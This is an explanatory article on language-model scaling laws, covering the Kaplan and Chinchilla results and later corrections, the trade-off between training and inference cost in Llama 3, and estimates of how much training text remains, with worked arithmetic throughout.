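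The gains were uneven. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 51 percent, where guessing gives 50. It answered 30 percent of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, while a smaller system that could look things up answered 45 percent. Both GPT-3 scores came from the same model with the same loss, and the loss curve did not show which tasks would improve.

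Part of the unevenness comes from how tests award points. Zhao and Ren point out that scoring rules can make smooth progress look like a sudden new ability. If a task requires ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes it in 11 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds in 60 percent. This helps a developer predict which new abilities a planned model will have only if the developer can also measure the single steps in smaller models.

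### Why the loss follows a power law

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory for any of their scaling laws, and said this made it hard to know when to trust them. Several explanations now exist, and a popular one, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), is that they arise from the many power laws in language itself. In Zipf's law, for example, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one.

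Zhao and Ren work through a simple version of this explanation. They assume that language consists of separate patterns, that the pattern of rank r occurs with a frequency proportional to r^−ζ, and that not knowing it adds an amount proportional to r^−β to the loss. A set of D training examples probably includes every pattern up to a rank proportional to D^(1/ζ). The rarer patterns still add to the model's loss, and summing their contributions gives an excess loss proportional to D^−((β−1)/ζ), a power law in the amount of data. Each tenfold increase in text reveals rarer patterns, which add less to the loss when they are unknown.

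Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and predicted an exponent from measurements of real text. Their argument starts with the fact that distant tokens are only weakly related. The strength of the relation falls with the distance n between them as n^−β, where β now stands for this rate of decline. In a sample of D tokens, random noise hides any relation weaker than about 1/√D, so the model can make use of earlier tokens only up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty about the next token falls toward its minimum as n^−γ when the model can use n earlier tokens. Combining the two gives

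excess loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

The formula has no adjustable constants, and it matched the slopes that Cagnetta and colleagues measured on a collection of simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. However, they tested only small models, and their theory covers the effect of data when model size and compute are not limiting, so it doesn't explain the exponent of 0.050 for compute.

Other work casts doubt on the idea that the data must contain power laws at all. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports them in models trained on random walks through networks of points, including data without any obvious power law. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents come from the design of the models. In their account the excess loss has three parts:

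- One part shrinks with the cube root of the number of training steps, because of the function (softmax) that turns a model's output into probabilities.
- Another is inversely proportional to the width of the layers. A model stores more concepts than it has room for, and they interfere with one another.
- The last is inversely proportional to the number of layers, which behave like many rough estimates that the model averages.

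If developers choose the best shape for a model, the last two parts together fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of parameters. The number of training tokens grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Compute (C) is proportional to parameters times tokens, so if both grow at the same rate, each grows with the square root of compute, and the excess loss falls as C^(−1/6).

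The two theories differ on how a developer could get a steeper curve. If the statistics of text set the exponent, choosing different text might work. If softmax and the other design features set it, better data can only lower the curve, and a steeper one requires a different kind of model. Researchers could test the theories by training one design on texts with clearly different statistics and comparing the slopes. Liu and Gore show that their exponents fit the published losses of three families of models, but they left out runs with too little training and call for more verification.

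### Toby Ord's objection

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the scaling laws are evidence of how badly AI scales. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he defines accuracy as one divided by the loss and rearranges Kaplan's law to show that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Methods that computer scientists consider practical seldom involve powers above 3. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, he added that a second halving of the loss would take another million times the compute.

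If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the millionfold increase needed to halve the loss would take 8.6 years. If chip prices also follow their trend, chips would become about 31 times as cost-effective over that time, so spending on a single run would have to rise about 34,000-fold. Starting from the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimate for GPT-4's training, it would reach about $1.4 trillion. On a constant budget, halving the loss through cheaper chips alone would take 35 years.

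Ord doesn't think better algorithms solve the problem. They reduce the compute needed for a given result, by a factor of about three a year in the estimate he uses, but they don't change the exponent. The Baidu experiments had shown the same for better network designs.

His arithmetic is correct for Kaplan's formula, but halving the total loss is a strange target because the loss on real text has a floor above zero, which the formula leaves out. Only the part above the floor can shrink. With Liu and Gore's exponent of one-sixth, halving that part takes 2⁶, or 64, times as much compute. At recent growth rates, this would take about two and a half years and a 23-fold increase in spending. The two exponents can describe the same stretch of a curve. If 30 percent of the loss lies above the floor, an exponent of one-sixth for that part looks like 0.050 for the total, and no amount of compute could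 halve the total. The million-fold figure therefore exaggerates the compute needed to learn what remains to be learned, but returns diminish by either measure.

The other reply to Ord is that people pay for what a model can do, not for a lower loss. By his figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Kaplan's law predicts that this lowers the loss by only 19 percent. Yet GPT-3 gained the ability to pick up new tasks from a few examples. Loss is also measured on a logarithmic scale, which makes improvements look small. For these two amounts of compute, the law implies that the typical probability given to the correct token rises from about 11 percent to 17 percent, and the advantage multiplies with every token of a longer text.

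Ord accepts much of this. He writes that financial returns might grow much faster than technical measures of quality, and that an expensive method can be worth paying for if the result is valuable enough. He still argues that steady gains from exponentially growing inputs can't continue forever, a point he repeated in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2026. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish when the gains will stop.

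Until then, the question is whether the value of better models grows as fast as the cost of training them, which has recently risen about 3.4-fold a year per run. One participant in the same thread read an OpenAI blog post as claiming that it does, but also described a simple calculation that suggests otherwise. If an AI system replaces people who earn a fixed hourly wage, completing a task twice as long is worth twice as much, so a developer loses out whenever doubling the task length more than doubles the cost. The participant found the fixed-wage assumption implausible and asked whether anyone had evidence of how a model's value changes with its abilities.

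## Chinchilla and the balance between model size and data

A developer with a fixed amount of compute must divide it between a larger model and more training text. After GPT-3, most developers followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to favor larger models. Gopher, a 2021 model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion. Both were trained on roughly as much text as GPT-3, about 300 billion tokens.

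In March 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the large language models of the time were much too large for the compute spent on them. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that a developer who doubles the size of a model should also double the amount of training text.

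### Three estimates and a full-size test

The team estimated the best split in three ways:

- **Training curves.** They trained each model size for four different lengths of time, then found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 amounts of compute.
- **Fixed-compute curves.** They chose nine compute budgets and spent each one on models of many sizes. Small models ran out of capacity and large ones ran out of text, so the loss formed a valley when plotted against model size. A parabola fitted to each valley gave the best size for that budget.
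- **A loss formula.** They fitted one equation to the final losses of all the runs and calculated the best split from it.

Each method gave a power law for the best number of parameters and another for the best number of tokens.

| Method | Parameters grow as compute to the power | Tokens grow as compute to the power |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed-compute curves | 0.49 | 0.51 |
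| Loss formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

For Gopher's compute, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the three methods gave a best model size of 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text.

| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
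|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| Natural Questions, with 64 examples | 35.5% | 28.2% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. Its overall score beat the 63.4 percent that professional forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023. Because Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, it needed about a quarter of the compute per token to run.

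The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind also used a better method of adjusting the parameters for Chinchilla, and because four times as much training text is more likely to include some of the test material. A smaller experiment isolated the effect of how compute is split between model size and data. DeepMind trained two models with 10²¹ FLOP each, one with 4.7 billion parameters, about the optimal size under Kaplan's law, and one with 2.8 billion, about the optimal size under DeepMind's own law. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

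### The three-term formula

The loss formula has become the standard way of writing the law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. Researchers find the five constants E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to real training runs.

- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. It shrinks as N grows.
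- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training text. It shrinks as D grows.

DeepMind's published constants contained errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated corrected ones:

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

Applied to the two DeepMind models, the corrected formula shows where Gopher lost ground.

| Model | Floor | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total |
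|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

The total losses differ by only 1.3 percent because most of each is loss that no increase in model size or data can remove. But by this formula, a model with a good balance of size and data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

The best split follows from the formula and the rule of six, C = 6ND. For a fixed amount of compute C, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), so

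L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N increases, the size term falls and the text term rises. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, 1 percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1 percent more tokens, so the developer gains nothing by moving compute from one to the other. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

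D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both powers are one half, and parameters and tokens each grow with the square root of compute. If the loss falls more slowly with text than with size, β is smaller than α and the tokens have to grow faster. The corrected constants give powers of 0.51 for parameters and 0.49 for tokens.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

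Dividing D by N gives the best number of tokens per parameter:

D/N = (1/G²) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

With equal exponents, the last factor is one and the ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every scale. With the corrected constants, the ratio falls slowly, from about 22 at 10²¹ FLOP to 18 at 10²⁴ and 16 at 10²⁶. DeepMind's training-curve method gives between 20 and 22 for models of very different sizes, and Chinchilla had exactly 20. Developers therefore round the ratio to 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier models had far fewer, with 1.7 for GPT-3 and 1.1 for Gopher.

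The rule D = 20N gives C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N is the square root of C/120. For 10²⁴ FLOP, the result is 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) quotes Kaplan's law for the best model size as N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × (C ÷ 8.64 × 10¹⁹)^0.73. Under this law, the best model size for the same compute is thirteen times as large.

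| How to spend 10²⁴ FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss by the corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-token rule | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 20 | 1.96 |
| Kaplan's law | 1.2 trillion | 140 billion | 0.1 | 2.02 |

The corrected formula implies that a balanced run could reach a loss of 2.02 with about an eighth of the compute. The real waste might be greater. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five of DeepMind's runs, including some with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because their losses were much higher than the formula predicts. The larger model would also need thirteen times as much compute per token to run.

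### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each step. Developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then lower it gradually. Kaplan's team used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model, and read off the loss partway through. At that point the learning rate was still high, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short training runs look worse than they were and biased the result toward larger models. They also pointed out that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters.

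Porian and colleagues tested the learning-rate explanation and found that it explained little of the gap. They first reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one thing at a time over more than 900 training runs. Their target was Kaplan's original exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan's team later lowered to 0.73 to account for inefficient batch sizes.

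| Setup, with each correction added to the previous ones | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's method | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model size (with a constant learning rate) | 0.50 |

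The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this layer out of its compute count, which understated compute by about 10 percent for the largest models and about 90 percent for the smallest. The team's warmup lasted 1.6 billion tokens, longer than some small models should have trained in total. These models needed extra text to get past the warmup, which made the best amount of text appear to grow slowly with model size. The team also adjusted the parameters only once every half a million tokens, so a short run contained just a few hundred adjustments.

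The experiment in the final row used no learning-rate decay and still reproduced DeepMind's exponent. Decay lowers the loss, and Porian and colleagues found that it helps more as compute grows, but it hardly changes the best split of compute between model size and data.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached much of the same conclusion mostly by algebra. Kaplan's team didn't count embedding parameters, which turn each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers. In models of similar proportions, the number of embedding parameters grows only as the cube root of the number of other parameters. By Pearce and Song's formula, embeddings account for more than 80 percent of the parameters in a model with 1 million other parameters, but less than 5 percent in one with 1 billion. So as small models grow, the parameters Kaplan's team counted increase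 faster than the total.

Pearce and Song took DeepMind's loss formula, left embedding parameters out of the count, and simulated models in Kaplan's size range. The exponent for how optimal model size grows with compute rose from about 0.50 to between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models, and from the same runs they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted embeddings and 0.74 when they didn't.

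Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, emphasized tuning more. They fitted scaling laws to models with only 4 million to 34 million parameters and found that six ways of counting parameters all worked reasonably well. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each scale, no scaling law was visible, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. This doesn't refute Pearce and Song, because Lourie and colleagues judged each way of counting by how well the law fitted, and laws that fit well can still imply different splits between model size and data.

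All of these errors shrink as models grow, so they would barely have affected GPT-3 itself. They mattered because the trend was fitted to small models and then extrapolated to larger ones. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.73 instead of 0.50 makes the recommended model almost five times as large.

### Errors in DeepMind's formula

In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce DeepMind's fitted formula. DeepMind hadn't released the data, so they reconstructed 240 training runs from a scatter plot in DeepMind's paper, reading each run's loss from the color of its dot. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20, which is also the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

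There were two causes. The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the text term by about 13 percent for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the fitting program stopped before it had found the best constants, because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. One of the lead researchers on the DeepMind paper confirmed this. The early stop also made the result implausibly precise. It put the exponent for parameters between 0.454 and 0.455, a range so narrow that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated it would take about 600,000 training runs to obtain.

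Once the program ran to completion, the formula agreed with DeepMind's other methods. The corrected fit still supported growing model size and data equally, at about 20 tokens per parameter, but the exact ratio was less certain than first reported. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the fit is consistent with anything from 4 tokens per parameter, for a model of 2 trillion parameters, to 40, for a model of 650 billion. The direct comparison with Gopher was unaffected because it didn't depend on the formula.

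Later work also supports the growth rates for parameters and tokens more firmly than the ratio of tokens to parameters. Liu and Gore refitted the DeepMind data and found exponents of 0.51 for parameters and 0.49 for tokens, but their own form of the law gives about 36 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which found that higher-quality text lowers the best ratio.

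### How researchers fit the law in 2026

Developers still use DeepMind's methods. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, describe fitting curves at fixed compute as probably the most popular method, and its users include Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and DeepSeek. Developers also often use the full formula to compare model designs. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, fits it separately to three kinds of model, each trained at seven sizes and with 10 to 160 tokens per parameter.

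Czech and colleagues found a bias in the fixed-compute method. The loss curve isn't exactly a parabola, so when α and β differ, the minimum of the fitted parabola is slightly off, even with perfect data. Testing too many models on one side of the minimum makes the error worse. On Meta's published data for Llama 3, the method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 percent compared with a direct fit of the formula.

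Such a large error wasted only 6.5 percent of the compute, because the bottom of the valley is nearly flat. Czech and colleagues estimate that this waste would cost $1.4 million, assuming H100s run at 50 percent utilization and cost $2 an hour. The $1.4 million figure matches the chip's peak 8-bit speed, and at its 16-bit speed the waste would cost about twice as much. Because the valley is so flat, training a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends also takes fairly little extra compute, and many developers do this to save on inference. Czech and colleagues say the largest models are still often close to the optimum.

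The formula itself fails when size and text are far out of balance. Because it simply adds the two terms, it assumes that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on more than 500 training runs and found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects add up to. They proposed one extra exponent, k:

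L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is DeepMind's formula. Fitting k to the data generally cut the average prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For runs well beyond the fitted range, the error fell from 5.2 to 0.7 percent on Meta's own data, which included only three such runs, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent on another team's data.

The difference between the two formulas matters most when splitting a large compute budget between model size and data. Fitted to the same runs, they give ratios of model size to data that differ by a factor of 100 at frontier compute. A small error in α or β is harmless within the range of the experiments, but the ratio depends on compute raised to a power that contains their difference, so the error grows as the formula is extrapolated further. Videau and colleagues report that their version follows the measured ratios more closely.

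In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) provide independent support from a European project to build open models. They trained models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. Formulas in which the effects of model size and amount of text interact worked especially well for models trained on too little or too much text. DeepMind's formula also counts every token as new, and Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that it predicts too low a loss when a model is trained on the same text many times.

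### Text demand grows with the square root of compute

The extra exponent k doesn't change the algebra for the best split between parameters and tokens. As long as α and β are close, both should grow with roughly the square root of compute, so a model trained with 100 times the compute should use about ten times the text.

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, the number of tokens in a balanced run will grow about 2.2-fold a year. Under Kaplan's law, it would grow only 1.5-fold. After five years, a balanced run would need 56 times as much text, compared with 9 times under Kaplan's law. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, a 56-fold increase would bring the total to 78 trillion.

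More chips can't fully make up for a shortage of training text. Under the corrected formula, a developer limited to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens could not get the loss below 1.89, however large the model. That would leave nearly half of the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the formula's floor for unlimited data and model size. With enough text, ten times the compute would remove about a third of that gap. A shortage of new text would therefore weaken the case for buying more chips for pretraining.

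## Llama 3 and the supply of training text

In April 2024, Meta released an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 90 times the 160 billion given by the 20-token rule. Meta (2024) put the best amount for a model of this size at about 200 billion tokens, but reported that the model was still improving at 15 trillion. With the same compute, about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, Meta could have trained a balanced model with 77 billion parameters. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 1.97 for the larger model and 2.02 for the smaller one.

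Meta accepted the higher loss because a small model is much cheaper to run. The 20-token rule ignores everything the model costs after training.

### Adding the cost of use

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added inference to the calculation. At two operations per parameter for each token served, the compute over a model's lifetime is

total = 6ND + 2NS

where S is the number of tokens the model processes for its users, counting both their requests and its answers. The developer chooses a target loss and looks for the N and D that reach it with the lowest total. If S is much smaller than D, the answer is close to the Chinchilla balance. As S grows, a smaller model trained on more text becomes the better choice.

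The table compares two models that have the same loss by the corrected formula, each serving 2 trillion tokens.

| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 260 billion | 577 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.0 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²² |
| Inference compute (FLOP) | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Total (FLOP) | 7.2 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10²² |

The smaller model takes about 20 percent more compute to train, but it makes up for this after serving 330 billion tokens. At 2 trillion, it has saved 28 percent of the total. Sardana and colleagues calculate a saving of 17 percent for the same case using DeepMind's original constants, which call for more training text.

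The case for small models is stronger in dollars than in compute, because chips spend most of their time waiting for memory when a model generates text. Sardana and colleagues assume 50 percent utilization in training and 1 percent in generating output. A balanced model with 70 billion parameters that serves 2 trillion tokens uses only 1.3 percent more compute than the equally good model that needs the least, but it costs 36 percent more than the cheapest one.

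The same arithmetic applies to Llama 3. By the corrected formula, a balanced model with 33 billion parameters and 660 billion training tokens would match the 8-billion-parameter model's loss with less than a fifth of the training compute. But it would need four times as much compute to serve each token, so the smaller model uses less compute overall after serving about 12 trillion tokens. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, and at that rate 12 trillion tokens would take just over three months. Meta also let others download the model, so much of the saving goes to whoever runs it.

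The break-even point is probably later than 12 trillion, because the formula exaggerates the value of so much extra text. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling, even for the smallest model at 10,000 tokens per parameter. But the more long runs they included when fitting the Chinchilla formula, the flatter the fitted curves became, so a formula fitted only to ordinary runs predicted faster progress than the long runs achieved.

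### The 405-billion-parameter model

Meta chose the size of its largest Llama 3 model by extrapolating from small ones. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it applied DeepMind's fixed-compute method to models trained with up to 10²² FLOP each, then extended the trend to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP it planned to use. This gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The model Meta actually trained had 405 billion parameters and used 15.6 trillion tokens.

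| Llama 3 model | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 69.4% |
| 70 billion | 210 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 83.6% |
| 405 billion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 87.3% |

The largest run used up to 16,000 H100s at about 400 trillion FLOP/s each. At that speed it took about 26 million chip-hours, which would cost $72 million at the October 2026 transaction price. The 8-billion-parameter run would cost about $1.4 million at the same speed. Training a small model far past the compute-optimal point therefore adds little to the budget of a company that is also training a large one. Doing the same with the flagship would have multiplied its $72 million cost. Meta also used the flagship to improve the smaller models in later stages of training, so its value didn't depend only on how many people ran it directly.

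Training the 405-billion-parameter model at 1,900 tokens per parameter would also have taken about 760 trillion tokens, which is probably more than the world's supply of usable public text.

### Estimating the stock of text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate this supply at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They start from the size of the web:

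- Google's search index contains about 250 billion pages.
- An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text.
- A token takes up about 4 bytes.

Multiplying these gives 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues get a median of 510 trillion because they use a range for each quantity, and the ranges extend further above these values than below them. The number of pages is the least certain quantity, with a range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

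Experiments with filtered web text suggest that developers can use only 10 to 40 percent of it without making their models worse. But a model can train on the same text several times, and Villalobos and colleagues treat this repetition as equivalent to having up to five times as much text. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting each one three times gives 306 trillion. The estimate of 300 trillion therefore already includes repetition.

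Social media and private messages might contain a few quadrillion more tokens. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will use much of this text, because using it would violate people's privacy and competing companies control it. They estimate that adding it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half.

The largest training datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection based on compute and calculated that a single training run would use the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. If developers train smaller models for longer, using five times as many tokens per parameter as the 20-token rule, the date moves to 2027.

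The estimate dates from June 2024, and one of its inputs may have been too low. It put Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, at about 130 trillion tokens. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post by Vladimir Nesov, cites a figure of 240 trillion before filtering. That is still within the range Villalobos and colleagues gave, and they estimated Common Crawl separately from the total.

### Text for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

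Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size would train a model with √(2 × 10²⁹ ÷ 120), or about 41 trillion, parameters on about 820 trillion tokens. Higher ratios of tokens to parameters would require even more text.

| Tokens per parameter | Basis | Tokens needed | Compared with a stock of 300 trillion |
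|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Chinchilla | 820 trillion | 2.7× |
| 40 | Roughly Llama 3's flagship | 1,150 trillion | 3.8× |
| 240 | Nesov's estimate for a very sparse model | 2,800 trillion | 9.4× |

The last row applies to mixture-of-experts models and counts only their active parameters. Nesov cites experiments in which, when one in eight parameters was active, the best number of tokens per active parameter was about three times that of an ordinary model. When one in 32 was active, it was six times. Multiplying Llama 3's 40 tokens per parameter by six gives 240 tokens per active parameter. At this ratio, even a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP needs 400 trillion tokens. The calculation combines two results and assumes that both hold at a much larger scale, so it is a rough estimate at best.

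A stock of 300 trillion tokens is enough for a balanced run of only 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about a seventh of the forecast. The simplest response is to use the remaining compute to train a larger model. With 300 trillion tokens, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP can train a model with 111 trillion parameters, compared with 41 trillion in a balanced run. By the corrected formula, the larger model reaches the same loss as a balanced run with about four fifths of the compute. With only 100 trillion tokens, the low end of the estimate, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP does no better than a balanced run with 30 percent of the compute.

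The formula implies that a moderate shortage of text wastes little training compute, but it comes from runs with less than a hundred-thousandth as much compute. Villalobos and colleagues also calculate that the gains from enlarging the model level off once they match those from about a hundredfold increase in balanced compute. The larger model would also cost 2.7 times as much to run. A shortage of text would therefore push developers toward the expensive models that Meta was trying to avoid with its 8-billion-parameter one.

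### Repeating text

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models to measure how much a model gains from repeated passes through the same text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes through 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained for one pass through 178 billion unique tokens.

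They describe the falling value of each pass with the formula

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

D′ is the amount of new text that would have the same effect, U is the amount of unique text, and R is the number of passes after the first. The constant R*, which they estimated at about 15, determines how quickly repeated text loses its value.

| Passes | Value, as a multiple of the unique text |
|---|---|
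| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock of text at roughly 50 trillion to 200 trillion tokens after filtering but before repetition. If it is 100 trillion, a run of 820 trillion tokens makes about eight passes through it, equivalent to 670 trillion new tokens under the formula. This would nearly close the gap, but it requires more repetition than Villalobos and colleagues thought reasonable.

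More recent work suggests that repetition can do harm. With too many passes, a model begins to memorize its training text, and its loss on other text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their runs, but their formula can't represent it. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters and added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest version, the penalty is

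P × R × N/U

where P is a constant fitted to the runs. The penalty is higher for large models and small datasets, so above a certain amount of compute, the best plan is to enlarge the model and make fewer passes.

They tested this with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, training the model that each formula recommended. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula called for 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the new one for 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better.)

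Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the underlying Chinchilla formula. Muennighoff's team had taken these from DeepMind's data, and they fitted the team's own single-pass runs poorly. With constants fitted to those runs instead, the two analyses agreed.

Repeating text does less harm when a model is trained with stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so discourages memorization. Using ten times the standard amount cut Lovelace and colleagues' penalty for repetition by about 70 percent. With 500 million unique tokens and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, it lowered perplexity from 18.2 to 16.6. A 2026 study by Kim and colleagues of pretraining with unlimited compute and fixed data also found that the best weight decay can be ten times the usual amount. Strong weight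 decay makes a single pass through the data less effective, so it helps only when text is scarce compared with compute.

All of these experiments are much smaller than frontier training runs. Lovelace and colleagues can't confirm that their constants hold for larger models, and Muennighoff and colleagues trained on no more than 900 billion tokens. A commenter on Nesov's post argued that a dataset of tens of trillions of tokens already contains the same facts many times in different words, so repeating it might help less than repeating a small one. According to a later comment, this idea should be easy to test, but Muennighoff and colleagues don't seem to have tested it.

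Developers can also supplement their text with computer code. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python could double the effective amount of training data, even for tests that involved only ordinary language. Code already made up 17 percent of Llama 3's training text.

### Synthetic text

Models can also write training text themselves, in large enough quantities. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, three times the text in Llama 3's training set. It is unclear whether a model can learn anything from such text that it wouldn't have learned from the human text used to train the model that wrote it.

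Villalobos and colleagues reviewed several experiments on training models with synthetic data. When researchers trained models on the output of earlier models over several generations, the text became more uniform and less realistic. Others found that repeated rounds of training on synthetic data brought shrinking gains, and eventually losses. Mixing in human text reduced these problems.

Synthetic data has worked best where a computer can check the answer. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games entirely by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic examples alone. In programming, a developer can generate many solutions, run them and keep those that pass the tests. Reinforcement learning on such tasks also provides a training signal that doesn't depend on human text. Essays and historical explanations are harder to check, although Epoch AI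 argues that judging a text is often easier than writing it.

Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Near the end of training, Meta's researchers tried adding practice problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. The 8-billion-parameter model's performance on the test questions improved by 24 percent, but the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. These problems weren't synthetic, but the experiment shows that a specialized dataset can help a weak model much more than a strong one.

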